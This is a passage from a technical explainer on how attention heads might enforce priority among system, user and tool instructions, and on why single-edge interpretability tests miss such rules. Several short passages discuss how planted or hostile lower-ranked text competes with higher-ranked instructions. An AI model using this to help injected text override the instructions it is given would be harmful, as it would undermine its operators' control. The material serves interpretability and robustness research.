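One remedy is to multiply every score by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes this, and Gollapudi and colleagues tried it with a factor that started at $0.43 \ln N$ for $N$ documents. With that factor, a priority key whose raw score is 3 higher than its rivals' would get 0.79 of the weight against 100 rivals instead of 0.17, and 0.94 against 10,000 instead of 0.002. The model gained less in practice. Rescaling closed most of its accuracy gap to a conventional search model, but with 10,000 documents the right one still received only 0.019 of the layer's attention weight, up from 0.0018. A learned sink barely helped, which makes sense, because adding a term to the denominator can't restore the weight lost to thousands of others.

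Logarithmic scaling also has some theory behind it. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which weaker scaling makes all the tokens' vectors collapse onto one direction, while stronger scaling stops tokens from exchanging information. The paper uses this result to justify the logarithmic scaling in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right scale depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score, so no single law fits every head. For a priority rule, this means that a long web page about opening hours may have little effect on a head that attends to language instructions, while a much shorter page full of sentences about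 language could draw most of its attention away from them.

### Soft attention as an approximation of hard attention

Theorists who study what transformers can compute often replace softmax with hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. This makes a priority rule simple to express. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) defines a small programming language, B-RASP, whose programs translate into transformers with hard attention and back. One of its operations searches the earlier positions for the last one that passes a yes-or-no test and returns a value from it, or a default if none passes.

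The travel assistant's rule takes three of these operations. Let $E(j)$ be true if the instruction at position $j$ asks for English, and let $\mathrm{tool}(j)$, $\mathrm{user}(j)$ and $\mathrm{sys}(j)$ be true if position $j$ holds a language instruction from that role. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
T(i) &:= \blacktriangleright_j [\,j<i,\ \mathrm{tool}(j)\,]\ \ E(j) : 0 \\
U(i) &:= \blacktriangleright_j [\,j<i,\ \mathrm{user}(j)\,]\ \ E(j) : T(i) \\
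S(i) &:= \blacktriangleright_j [\,j<i,\ \mathrm{sys}(j)\,]\ \ E(j) : U(i) .
\end{aligned}
$$

The triangle picks the last match, and the term after each colon is the default if there is no match. The user's line therefore defaults to the tool's answer, and the system's line defaults to the user's. The program needs three steps because its tests have only two outcomes. An attention head that gives system, user and tool keys scores of 9, 6 and 3 can do the same in one step.

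Picking the last match also implements the Model Spec's rule for instructions of equal rank, so a later request for Italian replaces the earlier one for French. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) examines heads that break ties to the left instead, and such a head would keep selecting the request for French.

Softmax handles ties worse. If the French and Italian requests both score 6 and there is no company rule, each gets about 0.49 of the weight, and the head writes a mixture of the two. The later request needs a recency bonus to win. Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, worked out one that works for any input of known length $n$. It replaces each score $s_j$ with

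$$
\hat{s}_j = 2\gamma n \left( s_j + \frac{j}{2n} \right) = 2\gamma n\, s_j + \gamma j ,
$$

where the original scores have a gap of at least 1 and a larger $\gamma$ makes the approximation more exact. Each position further right is then worth $\gamma$ extra points. With $\gamma = 3$ and 1,000 tokens, one unit of the original score becomes worth 6,000 points, which is far beyond anything measured in Gemma. A real head could get by with much less if it gave the bonus per instruction and not per token. Even so, rank and recency have to share the same limited range. If a second user request scores 9 to beat the first one at 6, the system key has to move up to 12.

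The same paper explains why approximations like this need something extra. An earlier theorem by Michael Hahn shows that in transformers with fixed parameters, bounded position information and smooth operations at each position, changing one token of an $n$-token input can change any output activation by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. Changing "English" to "French" in a company rule would therefore matter less and less as the conversation grew. Yang, Strobl and colleagues list ways around this limit, including scaling the scores with length, letting position information grow without bound, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that many transformers already have. They proved that, if the inputs don't grow too fast with $n$, soft attention can imitate a broad class of hard-attention transformers when the scores are multiplied by roughly $\ln(n/\gamma)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$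 now stands for the smallest gap between the best score and the others. The multiplier therefore grows much faster as the gap narrows than as the input lengthens.

### Strict priority or a trade-off

So far each role has had one fixed score, as if every instruction about language matched the query equally well. A more realistic score is the sum of a relevance term $r_i$ and a bonus $b$ for the role:

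$$
s_i = r_i + b_{\text{role}(i)} .
$$

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that if the vectors in the residual stream are sums of features, an attention score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. One pair could contribute relevance and another a bonus for system text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found heads that generally give higher scores to one class of key, such as names, because of a constant term on the query side. The bonus for system text would have the same form. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components, and found that scores are high when a query and a key align within one of them.

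Suppose relevance runs from 0 to 5 and the system role gets a 3-point bonus over the user role. The company has written its rule indirectly ("our staff can only check English text"), so the rule scores 1 for relevance and 4 in total. The customer writes "Reply in French!", which scores 5 and takes 73% of the attention weight. The bonus makes the system instruction harder to beat but doesn't guarantee that it wins, so this head trades off rank against relevance.

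Strict priority requires a bonus larger than the range of relevance, and it must exceed that range by about 3 points for the winner to hold 0.95 of the weight. If relevance has a range of 5, tool keys could score from 3 to 8, user keys from 11 to 16, and system keys from 19 to 24. The scores then need a range of 24, compared with 9 in the four-key example.

Some designs limit that range. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes a normalisation that rescales queries and keys before the dot product, so that the largest possible score depends mainly on learned parameters and not on the original vectors' lengths. This limits the bonus, but it also limits how relevant an attacker can make a planted sentence look. Whether such a head can implement strict priority depends on how training divides the available range between the bonus and relevance.

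IHEval scores dropped when the lower-ranked instruction had stricter wording. A trade-off would produce this drop if emphatic wording raises relevance, but so would other mechanisms, such as an MLP layer that adds up evidence for each side.

A very large bonus does its own damage. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, analysed what happens when every instruction key gets the same bonus $B$. They treat a layer as a set of if-then rules, of which $m$ applicable ones come from the instruction and $k$ from the rest of the context. The instruction's share of the attention is then

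$$
\frac{m e^{B}}{m e^{B} + k} ,
$$

and to override the instruction, the rest of the context has to push harder by a factor of up to $(m e^B + k)/(m + k)$. With 10 instruction rules, 90 others and a bonus of 3, the instruction's share rises from 0.10 to 0.69, and overriding it takes up to 2.9 times as much. With a bonus of 6, its share is 0.98 and the factor is 41.

But the other 90 rules include harmless ones, such as the fact that the customer wants museums in Lyon. At a bonus of 6, all 90 share 2% of the weight. Guardieiro and colleagues proved that the model still applies the harmless rules correctly if their weight stays above a threshold, and predicted that a larger bonus would make it neglect the question. In a small model trained on logic puzzles, a bonus of 2.5 made hostile text less effective and reduced accuracy on ordinary puzzles only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

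A specialised head largely avoids this problem. If its query matches only instructions about language, it can apply the priority rule strictly while other heads attend to the text about Lyon. The model would then need separate matches for language, length, tone, format and every other topic that instructions cover. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proved that the total size of a layer's keys has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of distinct relations it must recognise, divided by the width of the residual stream. Covering many topics would therefore require larger keys in total, though nobody knows how many topics a precedence rule would need.

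### A fixed bonus can't detect a conflict

A lower-ranked instruction should lose only when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Suppose the company's rule is "at most 200 words" and the customer asks for fewer than fifty. A forty-word reply satisfies both length limits. But a head with a fixed bonus still gives the company's limit 0.95 of the weight, so the customer may get 150 words. This happens because the bonus depends on where an instruction came from, not on whether its meaning is compatible with the other instruction.

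Earlier layers could supply what is missing, for example by changing a key. The customer's message comes after the company's, so a head at her words can attend back to the company's rule, and an MLP layer can then work out whether the two are compatible. If they aren't, it adds a feature to the residual stream at her words that means roughly "overruled", which lowers the score of their keys in later heads. By default, the two limits might both score 6 and share the attention weight equally. A conflict would lower the customer's score to 3 and her share of the weight to about 0.05. The company's keys can't change in response because its message comes before hers.

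The other way is through the query. By the time the reply begins, earlier layers can have gathered both instructions at the opening marker and compared them there. Let $c$ be a feature of the query that is 1 if they found a conflict and 0 otherwise. The score becomes

$$
s_i = r_i + c\, b_{\text{role}(i)} ,
$$

which a dot product can compute directly, since it multiplies features of the query by features of the key. The bonus then applies only when there is something to settle. This needs at least two layers of attention in sequence, and it settles every conflict in the same way unless the model keeps a separate $c$ for each topic.

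In both versions, earlier layers do the difficult part. The final head does give the company's rule most of its weight, and the weights do compete, but if her words already carry an "overruled" feature, the competition implements a decision that the model made earlier. Evidence that a head's weight shifts when a conflict appears therefore doesn't show whether the model chooses at that head or whether an earlier choice first becomes visible there.

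### Winning the weight and winning the output

A large value can make up for a small weight. In the four-key example, the company's key has twenty times the weight of the customer's. If attending to "French" pushed the reply towards French more than twenty times as strongly as attending to "English" pushed it towards English, the head's output would favour French. A ratio of twenty may be rare among ordinary words, but the sink shows that more extreme ratios occur, since it can take nearly all the weight and write almost nothing. The outputs of the other heads are then added, and some of them may also favour French.

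Adler argues that values act after the head has chosen a position, so they can strengthen a signal that the head has selected but can't reliably correct a head that keeps selecting the wrong one. That seems right for a single layer, which is all his model covers. A value matrix applies the same transformation to every token, whatever else is in the context. It could weaken everything marked as user text, but it would then weaken the customer's request even when no company rule overrode it.

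### Attention without softmax

Some transformers replace softmax with functions that require less computation. *Softmax Linear Attention* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes standard linear attention, in which the weight of each key depends only on that key and the query, so no key can suppress another as it can under softmax.

With unnormalised weights of 9, 6, 3 and 0 on the same four keys, the head writes nine parts English, six parts French and three parts German. English is still the largest part, so a later layer could pick it out. But the French contribution is as large as it would be without the company's rule, and two French requests are enough to outweigh the rule, compared with twenty under softmax.

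That difference comes from the exponential. If we kept the exponential and dropped only the division by the sum, the ratio between English and French would be the same as under softmax, because the division rescales the head's whole output by one number. But the strength of the output would change. A system rule alone would write its value with a strength of 8,103, and a tool instruction alone with a strength of 20. The lower branches of the if-else would be up to 400 times weaker than the top one and might be lost among the outputs of other heads. Softmax gives the highest-scoring instruction nearly the full weight, so the user's instruction has full force when there is no system instruction and little when there is one.

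Softmax also lets the query control how strict the rule is. Doubling the query vector doubles every gap between the keys' scores, which raises the top key's weight in the example from 0.95 to 0.998. Xu and colleagues show that in linear attention with common choices of function, doubling the query leaves the keys' relative weights unchanged. Their own design restores competition between heads instead of tokens, which takes less compute but is coarser.

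Dropping normalisation also has advantages. Ran-Milo built a head that uses ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero, and it solves his trigger task without putting weight on the first token because it can output nothing. Veličković and colleagues note that unnormalised attention also doesn't disperse over long inputs, but it makes items harder to rank meaningfully, and a priority rule depends on ranking.

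Other functions keep the competition but allow weights of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies one called α-entmax, in which the setting α controls how readily weights drop to zero. Once the top key's score leads by a fixed margin, that key gets all the weight, however many other keys there are. At α = 1.5 the margin is 2 points, so the company's key, with its lead of 3, would keep all the weight whether there were a hundred French tokens or ten thousand.

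## Why does examining one attention edge at a time miss the rule?

An attention edge is the link between one query position and one key position in a single head. Researchers tracing how a model reached an answer often study edges one at a time, partly because there are so many. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 500 million edges on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. But if a head applies a priority rule through key competition, the rule depends on how the keys' scores compare, which no single edge contains.

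In the four-key example, the user edge (from the reply's opening marker to the customer's request for French) scores 6 with or without the company's rule, but its weight is 0.05 with the rule and 0.95 without it. Someone who examined only that query and key couldn't tell that the head puts the company first.

When one key's score varies and the others stay fixed, softmax turns into an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024). The weight of key $i$ is

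$$
a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - L_i)}}, \qquad L_i = \ln \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_j} .
$$

The number $L_i$ summarizes the scores of all the other keys, and key $i$ gets half the weight when its score equals $L_i$. For the customer's key, $L_i$ is about 9 when the company's rule is present and about 3 when it isn't. The key's score is 6 either way, which is about three points too low to get half the weight with the rule present and about three points more than it needs without the rule. The rule affects the key's weight only through $L_i$, which an analysis of that key's edge alone leaves out.

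### Deleting one of two system sentences

Another way to study an edge is to delete it and see what changes, usually by replacing its score with a huge negative number before softmax. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), which studies a transformer that generates two-digit answers, used minus one billion. The edge's weight becomes zero, and softmax rescales the other weights.

This works well when the company has only one sentence about language. Deleting its edge hands nearly all the weight to the customer's request, which reveals the rule. (Zeroing the weight after softmax, without rescaling, would leave the customer's at 0.047 and hide it.)

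Now add a second sentence to the system message, "Our staff can only check English text", which also scores 9.

| System sentences present | System total | User | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.974 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Either one | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.950 | 0.047 |

Deleting either sentence lowers the system's total weight by 0.024, while deleting both removes all 0.974. The two single effects add up to 0.05, a twentieth of the joint effect. A researcher who deleted the sentences one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

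The problem is worse in real prompts, because each edge leads to only one token and even a short rule has several. If 20 tokens of the company's rule each score 9, deleting one of them changes the rule's share of attention by about 0.0001.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $\bar v$ be the weighted average of the values that the head reads. Deleting key $i$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a_i)$, and the average changes by

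$$
\bar v_{\text{new}} - \bar v = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(\bar v - v_i) .
$$

So deleting a key has little effect if the key has little weight, or if its value is close to what the head already writes. Each system sentence has a large weight, 0.487, but both call for English. When one is deleted, the other takes 95% of the weight it frees.

If we start with neither sentence and restore one, the system's total weight jumps from zero to 0.950. This restoring test finds sentences that a deletion test misses, because either sentence is sufficient without the other. Kramár and colleagues note that researchers use both kinds of test. Restoring can still miss parts that only work together.

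### Why gradients shrink when the head is sure

Running the model once for every deletion often takes too much compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and each one needs its own run to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each activation by the difference in that activation between the two prompts.

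For attention weights, the gradients are

$$
\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = a_i (1 - a_i), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_i a_j \quad (j \neq i) .
$$

Both are close to zero when one key has nearly all the weight, because the sigmoid is saturated, or flat, there. The company's key has a weight of 0.950 and a gradient of 0.047. If we replaced it with the key of a neutral sentence that scores 0, the gradient would predict that the weight falls by 0.43 (nine points of score times 0.047), but it would actually fall by 0.95. The gradient underestimates the effect even more when the head applies the rule more strictly. If the company's key had scored 12, the predicted fall would be 0.03 and the actual fall 0.995.

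Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B, an open model, where many keys and queries with large true effects ranked low in the estimates. Their fix recomputes the softmax exactly for each changed key or query and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. It takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the four-key example, it would recover the full 0.95. With two system sentences, it would give 0.02 for each. That is correct for changing one key at a time, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing both together.

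*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this problem attention self-repair, because softmax redistributes a removed key's weight to the other keys. Its solution includes changing the softmax temperature when computing gradients, which is the same as dividing all the scores by a constant. Halving the four scores would raise the gradient for the company's key from 0.047 to 0.17.

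However, softmax is only one source of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction at the patched component leaves most of the error. Their correction estimates the network's curvature directly, and its multi-step form cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

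The correction still treats each component separately. Changing two components together adds an interaction term for the pair. Zhang and Wang omit these terms because computing them all takes computation that grows with the square of the number of components. A single head with 1,000 keys has about 500,000 pairs. Omitting them is reasonable for ranking components by their individual effects, but in the two-sentence example, 0.93 of the 0.97 comes from the interaction.

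### How later layers compensate

Even an exact deletion can understate an edge's importance, because later layers respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer and by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

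The second number should usually be larger, since removing a layer also disrupts any later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it normally does. Some MLP layers that normally lower the answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network), so dropout can't explain the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also studies this effect.

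When Kamath and colleagues changed the keys in one of their examples, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to alter the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers start attending to the right place when earlier ones stop, but they left a fuller test for future work.

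Some of what looks like repair may be ordinary behaviour. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it. The cosine similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposed. The reversal also grew and shrank with the strength of the earlier layer's output. Removing a head's output would then remove some of the next layer's correction too, so the net loss would be smaller than the head's direct contribution. The pattern didn't appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and many circuit studies use GPT-2, so their ablation results may not carry over to newer models.

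The same information can also reach a position through several layers at once, without any repair. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model that sometimes took a shortcut by relying on a name instead of a description. Blocking attention to the name in a single layer lowered the shortcut rate by up to 41.2 points, but no single-layer block reproduced the effect of blocking four neighbouring layers together.

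This makes a null result hard to interpret. Suppose we delete the edge to the company's rule in one head and the reply is still in English. The head may have had no effect on the choice of language, or it may normally determine the language, with other heads compensating when the edge is deleted.

### Skip-trigrams that compete

The problem with examining single edges appears even in the simplest language models with attention. Elhage and colleagues described a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers as a collection of skip-trigrams, each linking an earlier token, the current token and a candidate for the next one. For instance, "French" earlier in the conversation could make "Voici" more likely at the opening marker. The QK circuit gives a score for the first two tokens, and the OV circuit gives the effect on the third. A researcher can calculate both without running the model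 on any text.

If skip-trigrams acted separately, each would add a fixed amount to a candidate's score, and a list of the amounts would explain the model completely. Fixed amounts can even imitate a priority rule. For example, if the company's choice of language adds 4 points to that language, the customer's adds 2 and the web page's adds 1, the company always wins, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. If the company has no rule, the customer wins. We therefore can't conclude from an English reply that any keys competed. With fixed amounts, though, the customer's choice of language adds 2 points whether or not the company has chosen one.

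Fixed amounts fail when one token determines which of the others should count. Suppose a hotel's system message contains either HOST or GUEST. The reply has to be in the hotel's language if the word is HOST and in the guest's if it is GUEST. One of them speaks English and the other French.

| Switch | Hotel speaks | Guest speaks | Correct reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOST | French | English | French |
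| HOST | English | French | English |
| GUEST | French | English | English |
| GUEST | English | French | French |

Suppose each entry in a row adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the model's preference for French. The first and last rows must both have positive totals, and together they use every possible entry exactly once. The two middle rows also use every entry exactly once, so their combined total must equal that of the first and last rows. But the middle rows' combined total has to be negative, so no set of fixed amounts can fit all four rows.

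One attention layer with two heads can implement the rule. Each word has its own position in the message, so a first-layer head can distinguish the hotel's language from the guest's. Suppose the first head gives HOST a score of 10, the guest's language 5 and everything else 0, and HOST has a value vector of zero. If the message contains GUEST, the guest's language gets 0.98 of the weight and the head promotes it. If the message contains HOST, HOST gets almost all the weight, the guest's language gets 0.007, and the head adds almost nothing to the output. The second head promotes the hotel's language in the same way, with GUEST in the role of HOST.

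"Skip-trigram" is still a useful term for what these heads do, provided the description includes the competition. The first head always has a correct entry linking a French-speaking guest to a French reply, but HOST can override it. The entry's QK score measures how strongly it competes, and its effect depends on what else is in the text. To predict that effect, we need to know which tokens tend to appear together, which depends on the prompts people write as well as on the model's weights.

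### What QK attributions explain

In larger models, a key holds much more than the identity of one token. To find out which parts of it produce a score, Kamath and colleagues split the score into terms for pairs of features, which they call QK attributions. They find the features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of a few features that people can often interpret. If feature $m$ has strength $f_m$ and direction $d_m$ at the query position, and feature $n$ has strength $g_n$ and direction $e_n$ at the key position, the score is

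$$
s = \sum_{m,n} f_m\, g_n\; d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_n \; + \; \text{(bias and error terms)} ,
$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and the usual division by $\sqrt d$ is left out. Sorting the terms by size gives a readable explanation of why the query and the key match.

They also measured how much each head contributes to the link between two features by multiplying its attention weight by the effect of its OV circuit, which shows which heads are worth explaining. Their earlier maps of a model's computation kept the attention weights fixed, so the maps could show that a model attended to the right word but not why.

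Kamath and colleagues say their method doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, because the pattern depends on competition between scores at different positions. To understand why a head attended to one position, a researcher may need to know why it didn't attend to another. The method gives attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but a researcher still has to inspect them manually to find those that matter for the competition.

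We can illustrate the difficulty by assuming that 3 points of each of the four scores come from being an instruction about language and the rest come from the role.

| Key | About language | Role | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| User | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tool | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sink | 0 | 0 | 0 |

QK attributions for the user edge would list the same two terms, at 3 points each, with or without the company's rule. The list would also make the two terms look equally important, even though the language term gives the user's key no advantage over the company's key, because both keys have it.

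Comparing attributions across keys fixes this, and for any two keys the comparison is exact:

$$
\ln \frac{a_i}{a_j} = s_i - s_j .
$$

Subtracting the user key's attributions from the system key's leaves only the role's 3 points, which give the system key 20 times the user key's weight. Subtracting the sink's attributions from the user key's leaves both terms. A feature's importance therefore depends on which competing key we compare against, and a real prompt may have thousands of them.

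Another Anthropic project, *Progress on Attention*, includes the competition between keys in its training objective. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say the core remaining problem is explaining why models attend where they do. Their proposed method, QK diagonalization, pairs each query feature with exactly one key feature, adds up the pairs' scores at every position, and applies softmax. They train the features to reproduce the head's whole attention pattern, so the objective would penalise features that explained the winning key but got the competing keys wrong. They describe the work as preliminary.

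### Measuring a key against its rivals

Instead of comparing keys two at a time, one can compare each key with all the others at once. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define relative attention as a key's score minus the average score of all the other keys:

$$
c_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s_j .
$$

Because $c_i$ is linear, it divides exactly among the earlier components that contributed to the score. Any key with more than an equal share of the attention weight also has a positive $c_i$.

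However, an average is a poor summary when one high-scoring key can take most of the weight. In the four-key example, deleting the company's rule raises the user's relative attention from 2 to 4.5. The change is in the right direction, but relative attention is positive even with the rule present, when the user's key gets less than 5% of the weight. In a long prompt, even the change nearly disappears. If we add 1,000 ordinary tokens that each score −6, deleting the company's rule raises the user's weight from 0.05 to 0.94 but its relative attention by only 0.015.

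The successor to this method, ACC++ (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*), works with the softmax weight itself. It starts with a head and an edge that received attention, and splits the query or the keys into small signals, each from one earlier component along one direction that the head's QK circuit can read. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the edge's weight, then removes the signals one by one, largest first, recomputing the softmax over the whole row of keys each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal therefore counts as important only if it raises the key's score relative to the other keys' scores.

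The resulting circuits are much smaller. On sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 215 edges, compared with 7,086 under the earlier method. Part of the reduction probably comes from the more precise definition of a signal, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using the true softmax.

ACC++ would also handle the two system sentences better than deletion does, at least on the query side. A query signal that favours system text raises both sentences' scores, so removing it lowers both. Without the role points, all the language instructions score 3, the system's total weight falls from 0.97 to 0.49, and the customer's rises from 0.02 to 0.25.

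But the method begins with edges that got attention. It could explain why the head attended to the company's rule, but it would probably never start from a losing edge, such as the one to the customer's request. Franco and colleagues also choose the threshold by a rule of thumb. When an MLP layer supplies a signal, the method doesn't trace what caused the layer to produce it. If an MLP layer detected the conflict and marked the customer's request as overruled, the trace would stop at that mark.

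### Isolating the part of a key that carries the role

Another approach starts from a hypothesis about what the keys compete on. The contrastive method of Lee and colleagues compares two sets of keys that differ in one property. For the properties they studied, the keys either match what the query is looking for or don't. They average the products of query and key vectors over many examples in each set and subtract:

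$$
\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k_{+}^{\top}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k_{-}^{\top}\,] .
$$

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, so the main directions of $\Delta C$ are the parts of the query and the key that carry the property. For the travel assistant, one set could contain language instructions from system messages and the other the same instructions from user messages. The difference would then isolate the role.

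To test the directions, Lee and colleagues swapped only that part between two keys. In a small head they trained themselves, swapping both properties it used moved all the attention from the original key to the target. In Llama 3.1-8B, they used lists of fruits, animals and other things, and swapped the part that encodes the category. This moved much of the attention but not all of it, so these heads probably use other properties as well. Swapping random directions moved far less attention.

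A swap suits a priority rule because it changes two competing keys at once. If the company's key and the customer's differ only in role, swapping the role parts would change their scores from 9 and 6 to 6 and 9, and their attention weights would swap too. If the weights barely moved, they would have to depend on something else, such as position or wording.

The method's main limitation is that a researcher has to know beforehand which property to look for. It would find the role if the researcher tested for it, but it wouldn't reveal that the head actually responds to how politely an instruction is phrased. It can also confuse two properties when a head has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

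Parameter decomposition doesn't need the property in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces matter on each input. It must be possible to remove any combination of the other pieces without changing the output much. This rules out the mistake from the two-sentence example. If two pieces back each other up, either can be removed alone but not both together, so at least one has to count as important.

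The two system sentences are also no longer a problem at this level, because the head processes both with the same weights. A piece of the query matrix that favours system text would affect every system token in the prompt. Pieces can also span several heads, which helps when heads perform a function together. In one layer, removing a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

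So far this has worked only on a small model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters and is a plain text predictor with no system messages to follow. The requirement about combinations also holds only roughly, since a long enough search found sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to trace how pieces influence each other, and they warn that gradients underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

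### Changing several keys together

The most direct remedy for redundancy is to intervene on sets of keys. With 20 sentences there are about a million possible sets, so a researcher needs a way to choose among them. The instruction hierarchy suggests treating all text from one role as a single unit. System, user and tool text then give only eight combinations, and the researcher can read the if-else rule directly from the attention weights in each.

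Testing random sets of components avoids the assumption, made when grouping by role, that role is what matters. Kramár and colleagues use random sets to check what their estimates have missed. They set aside the components that look important and patch random subsets of the rest. If each subset contains half of the remaining components, it includes both members of a given redundant pair about a quarter of the time. A large effect from a subset whose members all looked unimportant suggests that some of them can compensate for each other.

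Large deletions also cause a problem, because the head's attention weight shifts to the tokens that remain. If the whole system message is removed from a head's view, the head may attend instead to the user's instruction, a sink, or tokens it would never normally read. Replacing keys disrupts attention less than deleting them. *Represented Is Not Computed* replaced one token's key and value vectors with those from a different prompt, and only for the queries that produce the answer. For the travel assistant, the replacements could come from an equally long system message about opening hours, which keeps the number of competing keys the same.

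In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature for a correct answer on one option's tokens and added it to another's. Changing rival options in opposite directions can test the comparison between them, which deletion would only disrupt.

### What a single edge can still show

A large effect from deleting one edge is still good evidence that the edge matters on that prompt, because the errors described above mostly hide real effects. But the effect may come from rivals gaining weight rather than from losing what the edge carried. For example, when *Deneb-Vritra* blocked attention to the description, the model took the shortcut through the name more often. This may have happened because the model lacked the description's content, or because softmax gave the name more weight.

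Single-edge scores are also exact, whereas explanations of attention weights are usually approximate. If a head does give system text a bonus, QK attributions on individual edges are a natural way to find the features that produce it, since comparing keys can only show that one scores higher.

Unlike a shift in weight alone, the score of the user edge can help show whether a choice happens in a head or before it. If the weight falls when the company adds its rule but the score stays at 6, the keys are competing in that head. If the score falls, the query or the key has changed, and an earlier layer has probably already processed the conflict.

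## Have circuits been found that choose by competition among keys?

Researchers have found several trained heads that select one token from many because its key outscores the others. The best-understood ones select a number in a toy task, a name in a sentence, an option in a quiz question or a city in a list. None of them ranks system, user and tool instructions, but they show what determines the winner in trained models. In most of them, earlier layers compute which key should win or lose, and softmax applies the result.

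### Nested conditionals in a toy model

The simplest case comes from research on attention head superposition, in which several heads share a computation that no single head contains. The model is a transformer with one attention layer, two heads and no MLP layers that works on sequences of whole numbers. In the sequences that matter, the last number is 0 and exactly two of the earlier numbers are between 1 and 4. Each of the ten possible pairs, counting repeats such as 3 and 3, has its own correct next number, and the model memorises all ten with perfect accuracy.

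Both heads learn a strict order of preference. The first attends to 2 if the sequence contains one, otherwise to 3, otherwise to 4, and otherwise to 1. The second has the opposite order, with 1 first, then 4, 3 and 2. This is the nested if-else of the four-key example, except that training produced the scores.

What a head writes can also depend on which numbers are absent. Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to the 3 only when there is no 2, so its OV circuit can promote the answers for 3–3, 3–4 and 3–1 but not 3–2. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, and promotes the answers for 4–4, 4–3 and 4–2. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote. This works for all ten pairs because the two orders are exact opposites. A head that ranked instructions by role could work the same way. Attending to the customer's request for French would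 imply that the company had no rule about language, so the head could safely promote French.

The attention scores show the order directly, and the model has no earlier layer that could change a key, so confirming the order takes no intervention. But the order doesn't give any number authority over another, since the answer depends equally on both. Training also produces other solutions. When the queries and keys have fewer than three dimensions, the heads sometimes split their attention between the two numbers. A single head can also solve the task if it has at least four dimensions.

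Training can produce the default branch too. When Ran-Milo trained one-layer models on the trigger task, the model with softmax attention learned the predicted sink on the first token, and a model with ReLU attention did about as well without a sink.

### Two names in GPT-2 small

The classic example in a real language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

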